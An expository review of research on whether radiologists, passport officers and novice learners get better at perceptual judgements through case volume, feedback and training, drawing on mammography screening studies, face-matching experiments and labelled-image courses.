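Chick sexers who disagreed about a bird could cut it open to check, but a radiologist who decides that a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, shows nothing suspicious may never learn whether that was right. Researchers have checked the accuracy of millions of past mammogram readings by linking them to regional registries of cancer diagnoses. This makes mammography a good way to study whether people improve at a perceptual judgement by making it more often.

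Screening programmes offer mammograms to women without symptoms every one to three years. The radiologist either clears a woman until the next round or recalls her for a work-up. The work-up consists of more X-ray views, often an ultrasound scan, and a biopsy (a tissue sample) if the finding still looks suspicious. The radiologist who recalled her or a colleague may do the work-up. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. In England and Norway, two people read each one and settle disagreements by discussion or with a third reader.

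In the true and false positive rates below, a woman counts as flagged if she was recalled. In the American studies, she counts as having cancer if she is diagnosed with it within a year of the mammogram.

### Five cancers a year

Few women who come for screening have cancer. When researchers linked 469,512 American mammograms from 1996 to 2001 to cancer records, they found 2,402 cancers. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 1,000 mammograms a year sees about five cancer cases. One who reads only the American minimum of 960 every two years sees two or three cases a year.

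How often such a reader is right follows from the averages in a study by Buist, Anderson, Smith and colleagues (2014), *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance*. The American radiologists they studied caught 85% of cancers and recalled 9% of healthy women. For 1,000 mammograms, that gives roughly these results:

| | Women with cancer | Women without cancer |
|---|---|---|
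| Recalled | 4 | 90 |
| Cleared | 1 | 905 |

The radiologist can learn the outcome of about 94 recalls within weeks, and 90 of them will be false alarms. The radiologist gets no feedback on the 905 healthy women they correctly cleared. Feedback on the one missed cancer would be the most useful, but that cancer is found only months or years later, when the woman notices a symptom or has another mammogram.

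Radiologists may not learn whether they missed a cancer. At a 2015 US Institute of Medicine workshop on improving the reading of breast images, the radiologist Barbara Monsees pointed out that the National Mammography Database, which sends American radiologists statistics on their work, had no links to cancer registries. Its statistics could show how often radiologists recalled women but not what share of cancers they caught.

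Late feedback can also be impossible to learn from. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) studied 119 Swiss women whose cancers had appeared between screening rounds. Radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms and found visible signs of cancer in 37 of them. The other 82 had none, so feedback on them would not have taught the original reader where to look. Those cases meet neither of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for learning, which are usable cues and prompt feedback.

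Radiologists see so few cancers that they also have trouble judging their own progress. A reader who catches four out of five cancers one year and five out of five the next goes from 80% to 100% because of one patient. According to *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, a radiologist must read 2,770 mammograms a year before anyone can say with 95% confidence that their results are adequate, but the American average was 1,777.

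Rosenberg and Seidenwurm (2019) suggest in *Optimizing Breast Cancer Screening Programs* that radiologists may learn to find cancers and to avoid false alarms through separate processes. Reviewing work-ups gives them plenty of feedback on false alarms, but a reader with a small practice will never see enough cancers to learn from. If they are right, reading more mammograms should reduce false alarms much more than it increases the share of cancers caught.

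### More mammograms, fewer false alarms

The best evidence on how radiologists change over a career comes from 1.6 million mammograms that 231 American radiologists read between 1996 and 2005. Among radiologists without specialist training, the odds of a false positive fell by 11% to 15% a year over the first three years of practice, while the true positive rate held steady. First-year readers recalled 33 women for every cancer they found, compared with 24 for readers with three years' experience and 19 for those with 20 years' experience.

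Radiologists who had completed a fellowship in breast imaging, an extra period of specialist training, had no such learning curve and reached the recommended standards in their first year of practice. General training had given the others little preparation, since American rules required only 240 breast cases in six months before a radiologist could qualify. A fellowship provides more cases, more cancers and daily contact with experts, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of volume from the effect of teaching. Doctors also choose whether to do a fellowship, and those who do may have been better or keener from the start.

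Solveig Roth Hoff and colleagues analysed 2,373,433 readings by 121 Norwegian radiologists from 2006 to 2016, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *Research Shows Connection Between Radiology Reading Volume and False-Positive Rates in Mammography*. The false positive rate was 6.7% for radiologists who had read 500 mammograms in total and 3.6% for those who had read 20,000. It also fell with annual volume, from 5.3% at 100 readings a year to 4% at 4,000. The true positive rate stayed between 87% and 90%.

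If the radiologists had only become less ready to recall women, both the true positive and false positive rates would have fallen, so that can't explain this pattern. If the true positive rate was 88% at both ends of the Norwegian range, d′ rose from 2.67 at 500 readings to 2.97 at 20,000.

*Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) has the largest numbers, from 759 readers who examined the mammograms of 6.1 million women in England.

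| Mammograms read a year | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

A radiologist who reads 10,000 mammograms recalls 13 fewer women per 1,000 than one who reads 2,000, and finds the same number of cancers. The study did not trace cancers that appeared between screening rounds, so it can't measure the full share of cancers that each radiologist missed.

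Hoff attributes the fall in false alarms to experienced readers getting better at recognising normal mammograms. Readers see about 200 of those for every cancer, and each false alarm teaches them that a specific feature they found suspicious was normal. In Norway, less experienced readers also discuss disputed cases with senior colleagues. Exposure, feedback and teaching all help readers improve, but these studies cannot show how much each contributes.

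Reading more mammograms stops helping at some point. Norwegian radiologists who read more than 10,000 a year found fewer cancers, which Hoff attributes to fatigue. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm note that there were few such readers, and the English data show no fall in detection among people reading up to 15,000 a year.

### Why American studies disagree

American researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether radiologists who read more mammograms a year are more accurate. In the 1996 to 2001 data, 124 radiologists reported how many they read. Those who read more than 2,000 a year had 1.89 times the odds of catching a cancer compared with those who read 1,000 or fewer. If the low-volume readers caught 75% of cancers, for example, the high-volume readers would have caught 85%. But the high-volume readers also recalled more healthy women. After adjusting for how readily each radiologist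 recalled women, the researchers detected no link between accuracy and either annual volume or years of experience.

A later analysis of 120 radiologists and 783,965 mammograms from 2002 to 2006 found almost the reverse. The radiologists with the lowest volumes had the most false positives, and the true positive rate did not depend on volume. In the 2015 workshop talk *US and International Variation in Volume and Performance Measures*, Buist listed the way researchers measure volume as one possible reason why studies conflict. Some rely on radiologists' own estimates, while the later analysis counted readings at every facility where a radiologist worked. About two-thirds of the radiologists in the 2014 study read mammograms at more than one facility. A busy reader can end up in the low-volume group if the radiologist underestimates the total or a researcher counts readings at only one site.

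Other studies have had mixed results. *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances* lists earlier research on reading volume. For the true positive rate, the share of cancers caught, eight studies found no association with volume, five found that busier readers caught more cancers, and one found a curved relationship. For false positives, five found no association, five found that busier readers raised fewer false alarms, one found that they raised more, and one found a curved relationship. The studies vary in size and method, so counting them is a crude way to weigh the evidence, but a strong effect of volume on the share of cancers caught should have appeared more consistently.

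### Do good readers choose to read more?

No researcher assigned these radiologists a number of mammograms to read. The English study suggests that causation may run the other way, because accurate readers may be encouraged to take on more work. The researchers also note that high-volume readers have longer reading sessions, and that there is reasonable evidence that readers raise fewer false alarms as a session goes on. In that case the benefit would come from how they organise the day, not from a lasting gain in skill. The researchers also had no information on each reader's years of experience, training or access to feedback.

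Radiologists who struggle may also give up mammography. If those who raise many false alarms stop after a few thousand readings, the ones who reach 20,000 will look more skilled even if none of them has learned anything. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the same radiologists early and late in their careers, or assign extra reading at random.

Readers also see different patients. Susan Harvey, who directed breast imaging at Johns Hopkins, described to the 2015 workshop a group of radiologists who worked at several sites. At a site in inner-city Baltimore, they recalled 16% of women and found eight cancers per 1,000. At a suburban site, they recalled 9% and found three per 1,000. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that they came from two different groups of readers.

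In *Radiography advanced practitioners' clinical background*, Clerkin, Brennan and colleagues (2023) gave 60 mammograms with known answers to 22 British radiographers, staff who take X-rays and, with further training, also read them. The share of cancers they caught was related to weekly and annual volume, length of reading sessions, specialisation and years in the role. These factors usually go together, and 22 people are too few to separate their effects.

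### Following up one's own recalls

If feedback is what makes volume useful, radiologists who see what happens to the women they recall should improve more than those who don't. Buist and colleagues tested this with 96 American radiologists and 651,671 screening mammograms from 2002 to 2006. They counted the cases each radiologist both recalled and worked up in a year, and compared that number with the radiologist's accuracy the following year.

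| Own recalls worked up in a year | Radiologists | True positive rate | False positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | 36 | 81.1% | 6.7% | 2.38 |
| 26 to 50 | 23 | 84.6% | 8.6% | 2.39 |
| More than 50 | 37 | 87.0% | 10.3% | 2.39 |

The researchers took this as evidence that feedback from one's own work-ups improves screening, and suggested that radiologists do at least 50 a year. But d′, calculated from their averages, is almost the same however many work-ups the radiologists did. Radiologists who followed up more of their own recalls caught more cancers and recalled more healthy women, in the proportion expected from readers with equal skill and a lower threshold. They recalled 24.6 women for each cancer found, against 17.4 for those who did the fewest work-ups.

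The direction of cause is also doubtful. A radiologist who reads 1,000 mammograms and recalls 7% of the women has 70 cases that could become work-ups, while one who recalls 10% has 100. Readiness to recall would then lead to more work-ups, rather than the reverse. Measuring accuracy a year later doesn't solve the problem if radiologists keep the same habits from year to year. The groups also differed in training, since all five radiologists with fellowship training were among those who did the most work-ups of their own. Buist and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a trial that changed anyone's workload.

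The data could hide a real gain in skill. The most active radiologists found 45% more cancers per 1,000 mammograms than the least active (4.5 against 3.1), but the share of known cancers they caught was only 7% higher. They may have had patients with more cancer, although the women were similar in age and family history, or they may have found small cancers that would otherwise have caused no symptoms for more than a year. If a radiologist misses such a cancer, the woman counts as healthy and the reading as correct. The true positive rate and d′ would therefore understate the skill of a radiologist who learned to spot these cancers.

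On a different measure of accuracy, the radiologists with the fewest work-ups in the American study would look best. Isabelle Théberge, who studied screening in Quebec, divided the true positive rate by the false positive rate. By that measure, the group with the fewest work-ups scores 12.1 and the group with the most scores 8.4, because the ratio tends to be higher for radiologists who recall fewer women. In Quebec, busier radiologists had fewer false positives and about the same true positive rate, so the improvement there did not come from the choice of measure.

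In *Mammographic interpretive volume and diagnostic mammogram interpretation performance in community practice*, Sebastien Haneuse and colleagues studied 107 radiologists who read 117,136 diagnostic mammograms. These mammograms follow up abnormal screening results or examine women who already have symptoms. The odds of catching a cancer rose with the number of diagnostic mammograms a radiologist read, up to about 1,000 a year, and then levelled off or fell. Total volume and screening volume made no consistent difference. Cancer is more common in diagnostic cases than in screening cases, and radiologists get an answer sooner, so they may learn more from each case. Haneuse and colleagues describe diagnostic volume as important in forming a radiologist's threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal.

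### Where to set the threshold

Radiologists' thresholds for recalling women vary far more between countries than their d′ varies with experience. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm put typical false positive or recall rates at 9% to 10% in the United States and Canada, against 4% in the Norwegian study. They attribute the difference to law, habit, training and the example of colleagues, and say that American radiologists have no concrete incentive to recall fewer women. Patients often sue over missed cancers, which gives these radiologists a reason to recall more.

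*Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, a recent Dutch study, measured the effect of changing the recall threshold without comparing one radiologist with another. During normal work, 21 radiologists scored each mammogram from −100 for no suspicion to 100 for the highest. About five years of follow-up showed that 315 of the 40,829 screenings involved cancer. A randomly chosen mammogram with cancer had a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it about 91% of the time. The Dutch programme recalled only 2.33% of women. The study found that recalling fewer would miss a substantial number of cancers, while recalling more would gain relatively little.

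The 2021 study cites an analysis of more than five million screening episodes in England, in which every 80 to 84 additional recalls were associated with one fewer cancer appearing between screening rounds. Whether the extra recalls are worthwhile depends on how one weighs a late diagnosis against the fear and expense of unnecessary tests, which radiologists can't learn from reading more mammograms.

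American radiologists still vary more in how often they recall women than in what share of cancers they catch. In *BCSC's Performance Measures*, which the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium updated in 2026, 94.3% of radiologists reading tomosynthesis (a newer kind of mammogram that shows the breast in slices) were in the acceptable range for the share of cancers caught, but only 71.5% were in the acceptable range for recalls. The figures cover 2011 to 2021, and the consortium calculated the share of cancers caught only for radiologists who had found at least ten cancers.

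### Supplying the missing cancers

A test set can show readers as many cancers in an afternoon as they would see in years of routine work. Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, used 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with confirmed cancer. A radiologist who reads 1,000 screening mammograms a year would need about six years to see that many cancers. Etta Pisano, a radiologist at the 2015 workshop, argued that a teaching set is also better labelled than ordinary training cases, because biopsies have confirmed its abnormal cases, whereas a trainee in a clinic often has only a colleague's opinion. Other participants suggested slipping images of confirmed cancers into radiologists' daily work.

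However, better labels and more cancers do not guarantee that radiologists will get better at telling cancers from normal cases. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms through training*, radiologists read one set of mammograms with immediate feedback, then a second set. Their true positive rate rose by 11.4%, and they located abnormalities more accurately. But they recalled many more healthy women, and their overall ability to separate cancers from normal cases fell by 5.4% on the standard measure. The two sets contained different images, so a difference in difficulty may explain some of this. Berta Geller told the workshop that continuing education courses in mammography often raise the share of cancers caught without reducing false alarms. A course with many cancers may teach radiologists to expect cancer as well as to recognise it,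 and they would also need feedback on normal cases to tell the two effects apart.

More test sets may not help experienced readers much. *Optimising radiologist performance in cancer detection on mammograms* (Wells, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 871 completed test sets from Australian readers. Those who spent more hours a week reading mammograms did better, until performance levelled off at 5 to 10 hours for trainees, 10 to 20 for radiologists outside the national screening programme and 20 to 30 for those inside it. Completing ten or more test sets was not associated with significant improvement. These comparisons have the same weakness as the older volume studies, since better radiologists may choose screening work and longer hours, and people who find the work hard may complete more test sets.

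Regular reports on results are another form of feedback for radiologists, and Dutch screening units receive them along with target recall rates. *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance and provide recommendations* found that the units generally still recalled too many women at their first screening, even after the programme raised the target from 3.5% to 5% in 2016. The researchers could not separate the effect of the reports from other changes. A radiologist can also learn much less from a report on a whole unit's recall rate than from the image of a particular cancer they missed.

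Readers can improve a little without feedback if they already know what to look for. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, mammogram readers who were new to breast MRI had one day of training and then read a set of scans without feedback. They improved during the set, while readers with MRI experience did not. The newcomers had just learned which features mattered, and the repetition may have helped them apply that knowledge.

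## Passport officers and unfamiliar faces

Radiologists eventually learn what happened to most of the women they recalled, whereas a passport officer who accepts an impostor will probably never find out, because the impostor won't complain and no registry records the mistake. Officers compare faces all day, so researchers can study them to see how much people learn from many examples with almost no feedback.

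Passport officers have to decide whether two photographs show the same person, or whether a photograph shows the person in front of them. On tests with unfamiliar faces, the average person gets 20% to 30% of these comparisons wrong. Most people find the task easy with someone they know and assume they are equally good with strangers.

### A test at the passport office

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 49 officers in Sydney. They had done the job for an average of eight years and seven months, and some for more than 20 years. All but three had taken a short training module that taught them to compare faces feature by feature.

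In the first test, 34 students acted as applicants and brought numbered cards to the desks of 30 officers. An officer typed in the number, saw a photograph on a laptop for up to ten seconds, and decided whether it showed the person at the desk. About half the photographs showed someone else. The students did not know which kind of photograph the officer was seeing, so they could not reveal the answer. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs of other people and rejected 6% of the genuine ones.

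Real impostors would be harder to catch than those in the test. The genuine photographs in the test were only a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each false one from 17 students of the same sex. Real impostors are also much rarer. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is an impostor and an officer judges as the Sydney officers did. Among 1,000 applicants, the officer would doubt about 60 honest people and would probably catch the impostor. Further checks would clear the 60, so the officer would get feedback on the false alarms, but an impostor who got through would go unnoticed.

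Two years later, 27 officers and 38 students compared 84 pairs of photographs. The officers took much longer but overall were not reliably more accurate. They had a small advantage only when the pair showed the same person in a new photograph and an official identity photograph. Thirty officers also took the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard test with 40 pairs of photographs taken minutes apart on different cameras. They averaged 79.2%, against 81.3% for 194 people tested earlier.

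Officers with more years of service did no better on any of the three tests. The correlations between service and accuracy were −.24, zero and −.11, none of them statistically significant. With about 30 officers in each test, only a correlation of about .36 or more would have been significant, so a large benefit of experience is very unlikely, but the study can't exclude a small one. The comparison with students is less clear, because the officers were about 27 years older.

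Officers who do more comparisons have the same trouble. Some passport offices use software that searches a database and lists the faces most like an applicant's, and an officer decides whether any of them is the same person. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, officers who checked about 60 of these lists a day, or more than 13,000 in a working year, made errors on over half of the test lists and were only as accurate as untrained students.

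### Repetition without answers

Years of service are a rough measure of exposure, but experimenters can control repetition directly. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, gave 113 people the same 80 pairs of faces three times in one session, without feedback.

| Attempt | All pairs correct | Same-person pairs correct | Different-person pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 81.8% | 85.0% | 78.7% |
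| Second | 81.0% | 90.3% | 71.7% |
| Third | 80.8% | 92.2% | 69.5% |

Over a single session, people did not get better at telling faces apart, but they became more likely to answer "same". An officer who changed in this way would send fewer honest applicants for extra checks and let in more impostors. Another 83 people took the test once a week for three weeks. They did not improve either, but their answers shifted less, so tiredness or boredom may have caused part of the shift in the single session.

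### Ten minutes of feedback

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Feedback training for facial image comparison*, tested whether people improve if they learn the right answers. They randomly assigned 84 students to judge the 40 pairs of the Glasgow test with or without feedback, a task that took about ten minutes. After each judgement, the feedback group learned whether they had been right while both faces were still on screen. Between the first eight pairs and the last eight, their accuracy rose from 82% to 92%, while the other group stayed at 85%. Their d′ also rose, from 2.56 to 3.68, so the improvement did not come simply from favouring one answer more often.

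The feedback group happened to start slightly lower, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The two groups' averages over all 40 pairs were only about three points apart. The students might also have learned something specific to these photographs, which all had the same lighting and pose.

A second experiment therefore tested transfer. The researchers screened 1,440 students with ten difficult pairs and recruited 56 who got all ten right and 56 who averaged about five, no better than guessing. Each student judged 168 pairs from the Glasgow test, with or without feedback. They then judged new faces without feedback, using photographs from the internet that varied widely in lighting, expression and camera. The table gives the average d′ for each group.

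| Group | Glasgow test, no feedback | Glasgow test, feedback | New unfamiliar faces, after no feedback | New unfamiliar faces, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at the start | 2.84 | 3.53 | 1.16 | 1.45 |
| Strong at the start | 3.73 | 4.07 | 1.70 | 1.63 |

The students who started out weak did better on new faces if they had received feedback. For someone who doesn't lean towards either answer, the gain is equivalent to a rise from about 72% correct to 77%. Feedback closed roughly half the gap between the weak students and the strong students who had no feedback. It didn't help the strong students on new faces, perhaps because some pairs of photographs don't contain enough information to show whether the faces match.

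Feedback did not help students match faces they already knew, so greater effort is an unlikely explanation for the gain. White and colleagues suggest that feedback shows people the task is harder than they thought, and that they then attend to the features that best indicate identity. The transfer test came straight after the training, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last a week.

Half of the Glasgow pairs showed different people, whereas almost all real applicants are genuine. If an officer hears "correct" after nearly every acceptance, the feedback may teach the officer to stop looking for fakes. *You shall not pass* reports experiments in which false identity cards were rare and feedback helped only in some circumstances. It also cites an argument by Papesh and colleagues that people's tendency to miss rare fakes arises only when they receive feedback. Officers would probably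 need to see extra fakes as well as receive feedback. White and colleagues suggest adding short feedback sessions to officers' routine, much as airport security already does for its screeners.

### Courses that staff believed in

Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed 11 courses for police, border and passport staff. All taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison and included exercises with feedback. The researchers then tested four of the courses.

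Two one-hour online courses did not make students more accurate. A half-day course did not help 204 staff of an Australian agency, who had compared faces at work for seven years on average. Yet 93% of them believed they had improved, compared with 31% of a control group who took a course on resolving conflicts.

A three-day course for British police staff worked a little better. The 32 trainees improved on the Glasgow test but not on pictures like those in their casework, such as a police photograph next to a blurred security camera image. They scored 72% on these after the course, compared with 71% for untrained students. The trainees did no better on the second set of casework pictures, although the course had used the first set for a feedback exercise.

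These results are evidence against the idea that any amount of feedback is enough. But the first set had only 24 casework pairs, and the blurred images may have lacked the details that trainees had learned to compare. The reviewers also saw only the slides and online modules, so they could not tell how much feedback the instructors gave. A few corrected examples after hours of anatomy are very different from White and colleagues' 168 corrected judgements in a row.

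It also helps to tell people which features to compare. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, which adapts this method to AI-generated faces, reports that people in a later study by Towler became 6% more accurate after learning to compare the most informative parts of a face, such as the ears and eyes. Biederman and Shiffrar's instruction sheet helped novices far more with chicks, but the outline of one bump is enough to identify the sex of most chicks, while no single feature is enough to tell whether two photographs show the same person.

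### What forensic examiners have

Forensic facial examiners, who compare faces for criminal investigations and courts, do outperform novices. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 20 very difficult pairs of faces to examiners and four other groups. These included reviewers, who also compare faces professionally but faster and less rigorously, and super-recognisers, who have exceptional face recognition but no formal training in it. The scores below are the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen same-person pair higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so guessing gives 0.50.

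| Group | People | Median score | Share who beat 95% of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | – |

The differences among the top three groups could be due to chance. Each of those groups included someone who scored below the typical student. The students were at a disadvantage because they took the test in one sitting, while everyone else had three months. Examiners and reviewers could also use their laboratories' tools.

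*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) compared tests that showed each pair of faces for either two or 30 seconds. Examiners did better than students only with 30 seconds, while super-recognisers did better with either. On a professional test with 20 pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate, but examiners took 8.7 hours on average and super-recognisers took 1.1 hours. The examiners' skill is therefore largely a slow method of comparing features, which would be hard to use on a queue of applicants.

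Examiners also have other advantages over passport officers. In the 2019 paper, Towler and colleagues mention longer training, mentoring from senior colleagues, feedback on decisions, and chances for deliberate practice. They also cite an experiment that gives some support to mentoring, in which weak matchers who had worked in pairs with strong ones did better on later tests. But a mentor can also be wrong about a face, so a mentor's opinion is not the same as a correct label. Nobody has separated the effects of mentoring, feedback, time and method, and people who are good with faces may be more likely to become examiners.

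*Jack of all trades, master of one* tested 85 face, fingerprint and firearms examiners within and outside their own fields. Each group did better than the others on the kind of evidence it worked with. Training could explain this, though people may instead choose the field that suits them. The examiners also beat novices outside their own fields, so they seem to have some general skill or care in comparing images.

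Examiners and super-recognisers also differ in how they express confidence. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole rating scale and agreed with one another more, while super-recognisers mostly chose highly confident answers. On the professional test in the 2023 study, examiners never declared with high confidence that two different people were the same person, but super-recognisers sometimes did. Even if examiners were naturally talented, training may have taught them when to be cautious, which matters because a confident error can send someone to prison.

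### Are some people simply better with faces?

Practice and feedback may matter less than natural ability. Some Sydney officers got every answer right, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing gives 50%. *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* (2025) summarises the evidence that face recognition ability has a strong genetic basis, stays stable over time and is hard to improve with training. Carragher and Hancock cite correlations of .65 to .78 between people's first and second scores on the same face matching test. If ability is mostly fixed, years at a passport desk would not improve accuracy even with perfect feedback, and offices should choose their staff more carefully.

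Recent police research gives some support to selecting officers for their skill with faces. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, analysed results from 270 Berlin officers, 68 of whom met a laboratory definition of super-recogniser. As a group, the super-recognisers did better on all five tests based on real police material. If scores follow bell curves, the average super-recogniser would beat about 66% of the other officers on the test with the smallest gap and about 91% on the test with the largest. But the laboratory tests did not predict well which individuals would do well on the police material. Researchers also disagree about how broad the ability is. *Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance on independent measures* (2025) reported that 32 super-recognisers beat matched controls on perceiving, matching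 and remembering faces, but *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* points to low correlations between different matching tests.

There is a strong case that ability explains why people differ, but it is a weaker argument that feedback is useless. Training could raise everyone's score without changing their ranking, so a stable ranking doesn't mean that nobody can improve. Genetic studies have a similar limit. If almost nobody gets feedback on strangers' faces, feedback can't account for the differences between people, just as practice couldn't explain differences among violinists who had all practised equally.

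White and colleagues assigned feedback at random, so their experiments separate the two explanations better than the passport office tests can. Feedback helped weak matchers but did little for strong ones, so its benefit depends on how well people already match faces. An office that wanted accurate officers quickly would do better to recruit people who already match faces well, and could use feedback to help its weaker existing staff. To learn whether feedback can do more, researchers would have to spend months regularly showing working officers fakes and immediately telling them the right answer, then test them on new faces some time after the feedback stopped.

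## Short courses of labelled images

In a short laboratory course, researchers can control how many images beginners see, which ones, and what the beginners learn about each, so they can test the effect of each factor separately. They can't do this in hospitals and passport offices, where they don't choose which cases staff see.

### The same birds with different labels

Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg (2005), in *The Training and Transfer of Real-World Perceptual Expertise*, varied the labels students learned for two families of birds while showing them each family equally often. Over a week, college students looked at photographs of ten species of owl and ten species of wading bird, such as herons and ibises. Half learned to name the species of each owl but called every wading bird a "wading bird". The other half learned the wading birds by species and called every owl an "owl". Everyone got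 feedback.

Before and after the course, the students saw two birds one after the other, each for 0.15 seconds, and said whether they belonged to the same species. The table gives the average d′.

| Test photographs | Birds learned by family | Birds learned by species |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs, before the course | 1.66 | 1.87 |
| Training photographs, after the course | 2.21 | 4.13 |
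| New photographs of the same wading birds | 1.85 | 2.37 |
| New photographs of the same owls | 1.85 | 2.81 |
| New species of wading bird | 1.87 | 2.24 |
| New species of owl | 1.67 | 1.90 |

Seeing birds with only a family label improved students' d′ on the training photographs by about a quarter as much as learning the species did. On new photographs, they scored about the same as before training. Species labels helped with new photographs and with new species of wading bird, but the advantage for new species of owl was small enough to be chance. Much of the gain from species labels was specific to the pictures students had studied, since d′ fell from over 4 on those to between 2.3 and 2.9 on new pictures of the same birds.

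Tanaka and colleagues conclude that exposure alone does not produce expertise. But the two kinds of label also led students to look at the birds differently. Anyone can tell an owl from a heron at a glance, so students learning family labels had no reason to look closely. On the second day they took about 0.9 seconds to answer a family question and 1.4 seconds to answer a species question, so they probably looked longer at the birds they were learning by species. The species labels may have worked mainly by directing attention, as Horsey thinks instruction does for chick sexers. The researchers dropped 7 of the 28 students, who had failed to learn the first six species on the first day, so the gains may be larger than most people would achieve.

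### Showing learners where to look

Johnston, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual Learning of Appendicitis Diagnosis in Radiological Images*, tested what kind of feedback beginners need. They used 200 CT images (X-ray slices through the body), each showing the appendix of a different patient. Half showed appendicitis. Twelve radiologists judged the images with more than 90% accuracy from the start, so a single slice usually contained enough information for a diagnosis.

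The beginners first watched a ten-minute slideshow about normal and inflamed appendixes. On each of the next five days, they judged the same 160 images in random order, which took 20 to 25 minutes. After each answer, the screen showed whether they were right, with an arrow pointing to the appendix. On the last day, they judged the 40 images the researchers had held back. Separate groups took versions of the course without the arrow or with the easier images first. The percentages in the table are the accuracy each d′ would give someone who doesn't lean towards either answer.

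| Group | People | Training images, end of course | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, arrow | 49 | 0.97 (69%) | 1.18 (72%) |
| Students, no arrow | 14 | 0.33 (57%) | 0.52 (60%) |
| Students, arrow, easy images first | 12 | 1.63 (79%) on easy images, 0.41 (58%) on hard ones | 0.95 (68%) |

With the arrow, about two hours of training took students from guessing to roughly 70% accuracy. They did as well on new images as on old ones, and not reliably worse on images flipped upside down or left to right. The students had therefore learned something general about appendicitis, although they were still far less accurate than the radiologists. The students and radiologists also found different images difficult, with a correlation of only .22 between their accuracy on individual images. In Biederman and Shiffrar's study, the correlation between instructed novices and professional chick sexers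 was .82.

Without the arrow, students learned much less, and on new images they were not reliably better than guessing. The researchers ran these groups one after another without assigning students at random, and a study with 14 students in a group could miss a modest gain. But the result makes sense, because most of an abdominal scan has nothing to do with the appendix, and hearing "wrong" doesn't tell a beginner which part they misread. Carlson's circles on the chick photographs solved the same problem. White and colleagues' students improved at matching faces when told only whether they were right, but they didn't have to search for the face.

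Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, taught people to spot hip fractures by showing the X-ray again after each mistake, with arrows pointing to any fracture. The more able students matched qualified radiologists after less than an hour of training. Johnston and colleagues contrast this study with their own, saying it used right-or-wrong feedback alone, but because learners also saw the arrows, the two studies don't conflict.

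### Easy images, hard images and repeats

Ericsson advises learners to work on tasks just beyond their reach, but it is unclear how to apply that to images. In the appendicitis study, starting with easy images did not help. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the features that identify an easy case may be of little use for a hard one. But they ranked the images by other students' average scores, and an order based on each learner's own mistakes might work better. Working mostly on hard cases doesn't seem to help either. Chen and colleagues found that students learned less from a course with additional difficult X-rays.

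Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2025), in *L-WISE*, had more success with an easy-to-hard order. They used a neural network to estimate how difficult people would find each image, and started learners on the easier ones. They also used the network to alter the early images so that the correct category stood out more, for example by enlarging the distinctive wing spots of one moth species. The alterations weakened as the course went on, and the final test used new, unaltered images.

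Learners who took this course classified moths, skin lesions and tissue samples more accurately than a control group, and finished training 20% to 23% faster. Their margin above guessing was 33% to 72% larger than the control group's. With four species of moth, guessing gives 25%, so if a control learner scored 50%, a learner with a 58% larger margin would score about 65%. The main comparison changed both the order and the images, so it does not show how much the order helped.

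Learners may not need a new image on every trial. Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, trained novices to say which of two chest X-rays contained a tumour. One group saw 30 pairs six times each, and the other saw 60 pairs three times each. The two groups improved by similar amounts on new X-rays. Kellman and Massey argue that varied examples matter, but 30 pairs may have been varied enough for this task.

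### How an adaptive module works

After the experiment with aircraft instruments, Kellman developed a type of software called a perceptual and adaptive learning module. *Accelerating expertise* (Kellman and Krasne, 2018) describes one that teaches doctors and medical students to read electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. The module covers 15 diagnoses and typically has 30 to 40 tracings of each, all from different patients.

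On each trial, the learner sees a tracing and four possible diagnoses, and has 30 seconds to choose one. The module then gives the correct answer, describes the main features of that diagnosis and marks them on the tracing. If the learner was right, it also shows how long the answer took. The next tracing usually shows a different diagnosis.

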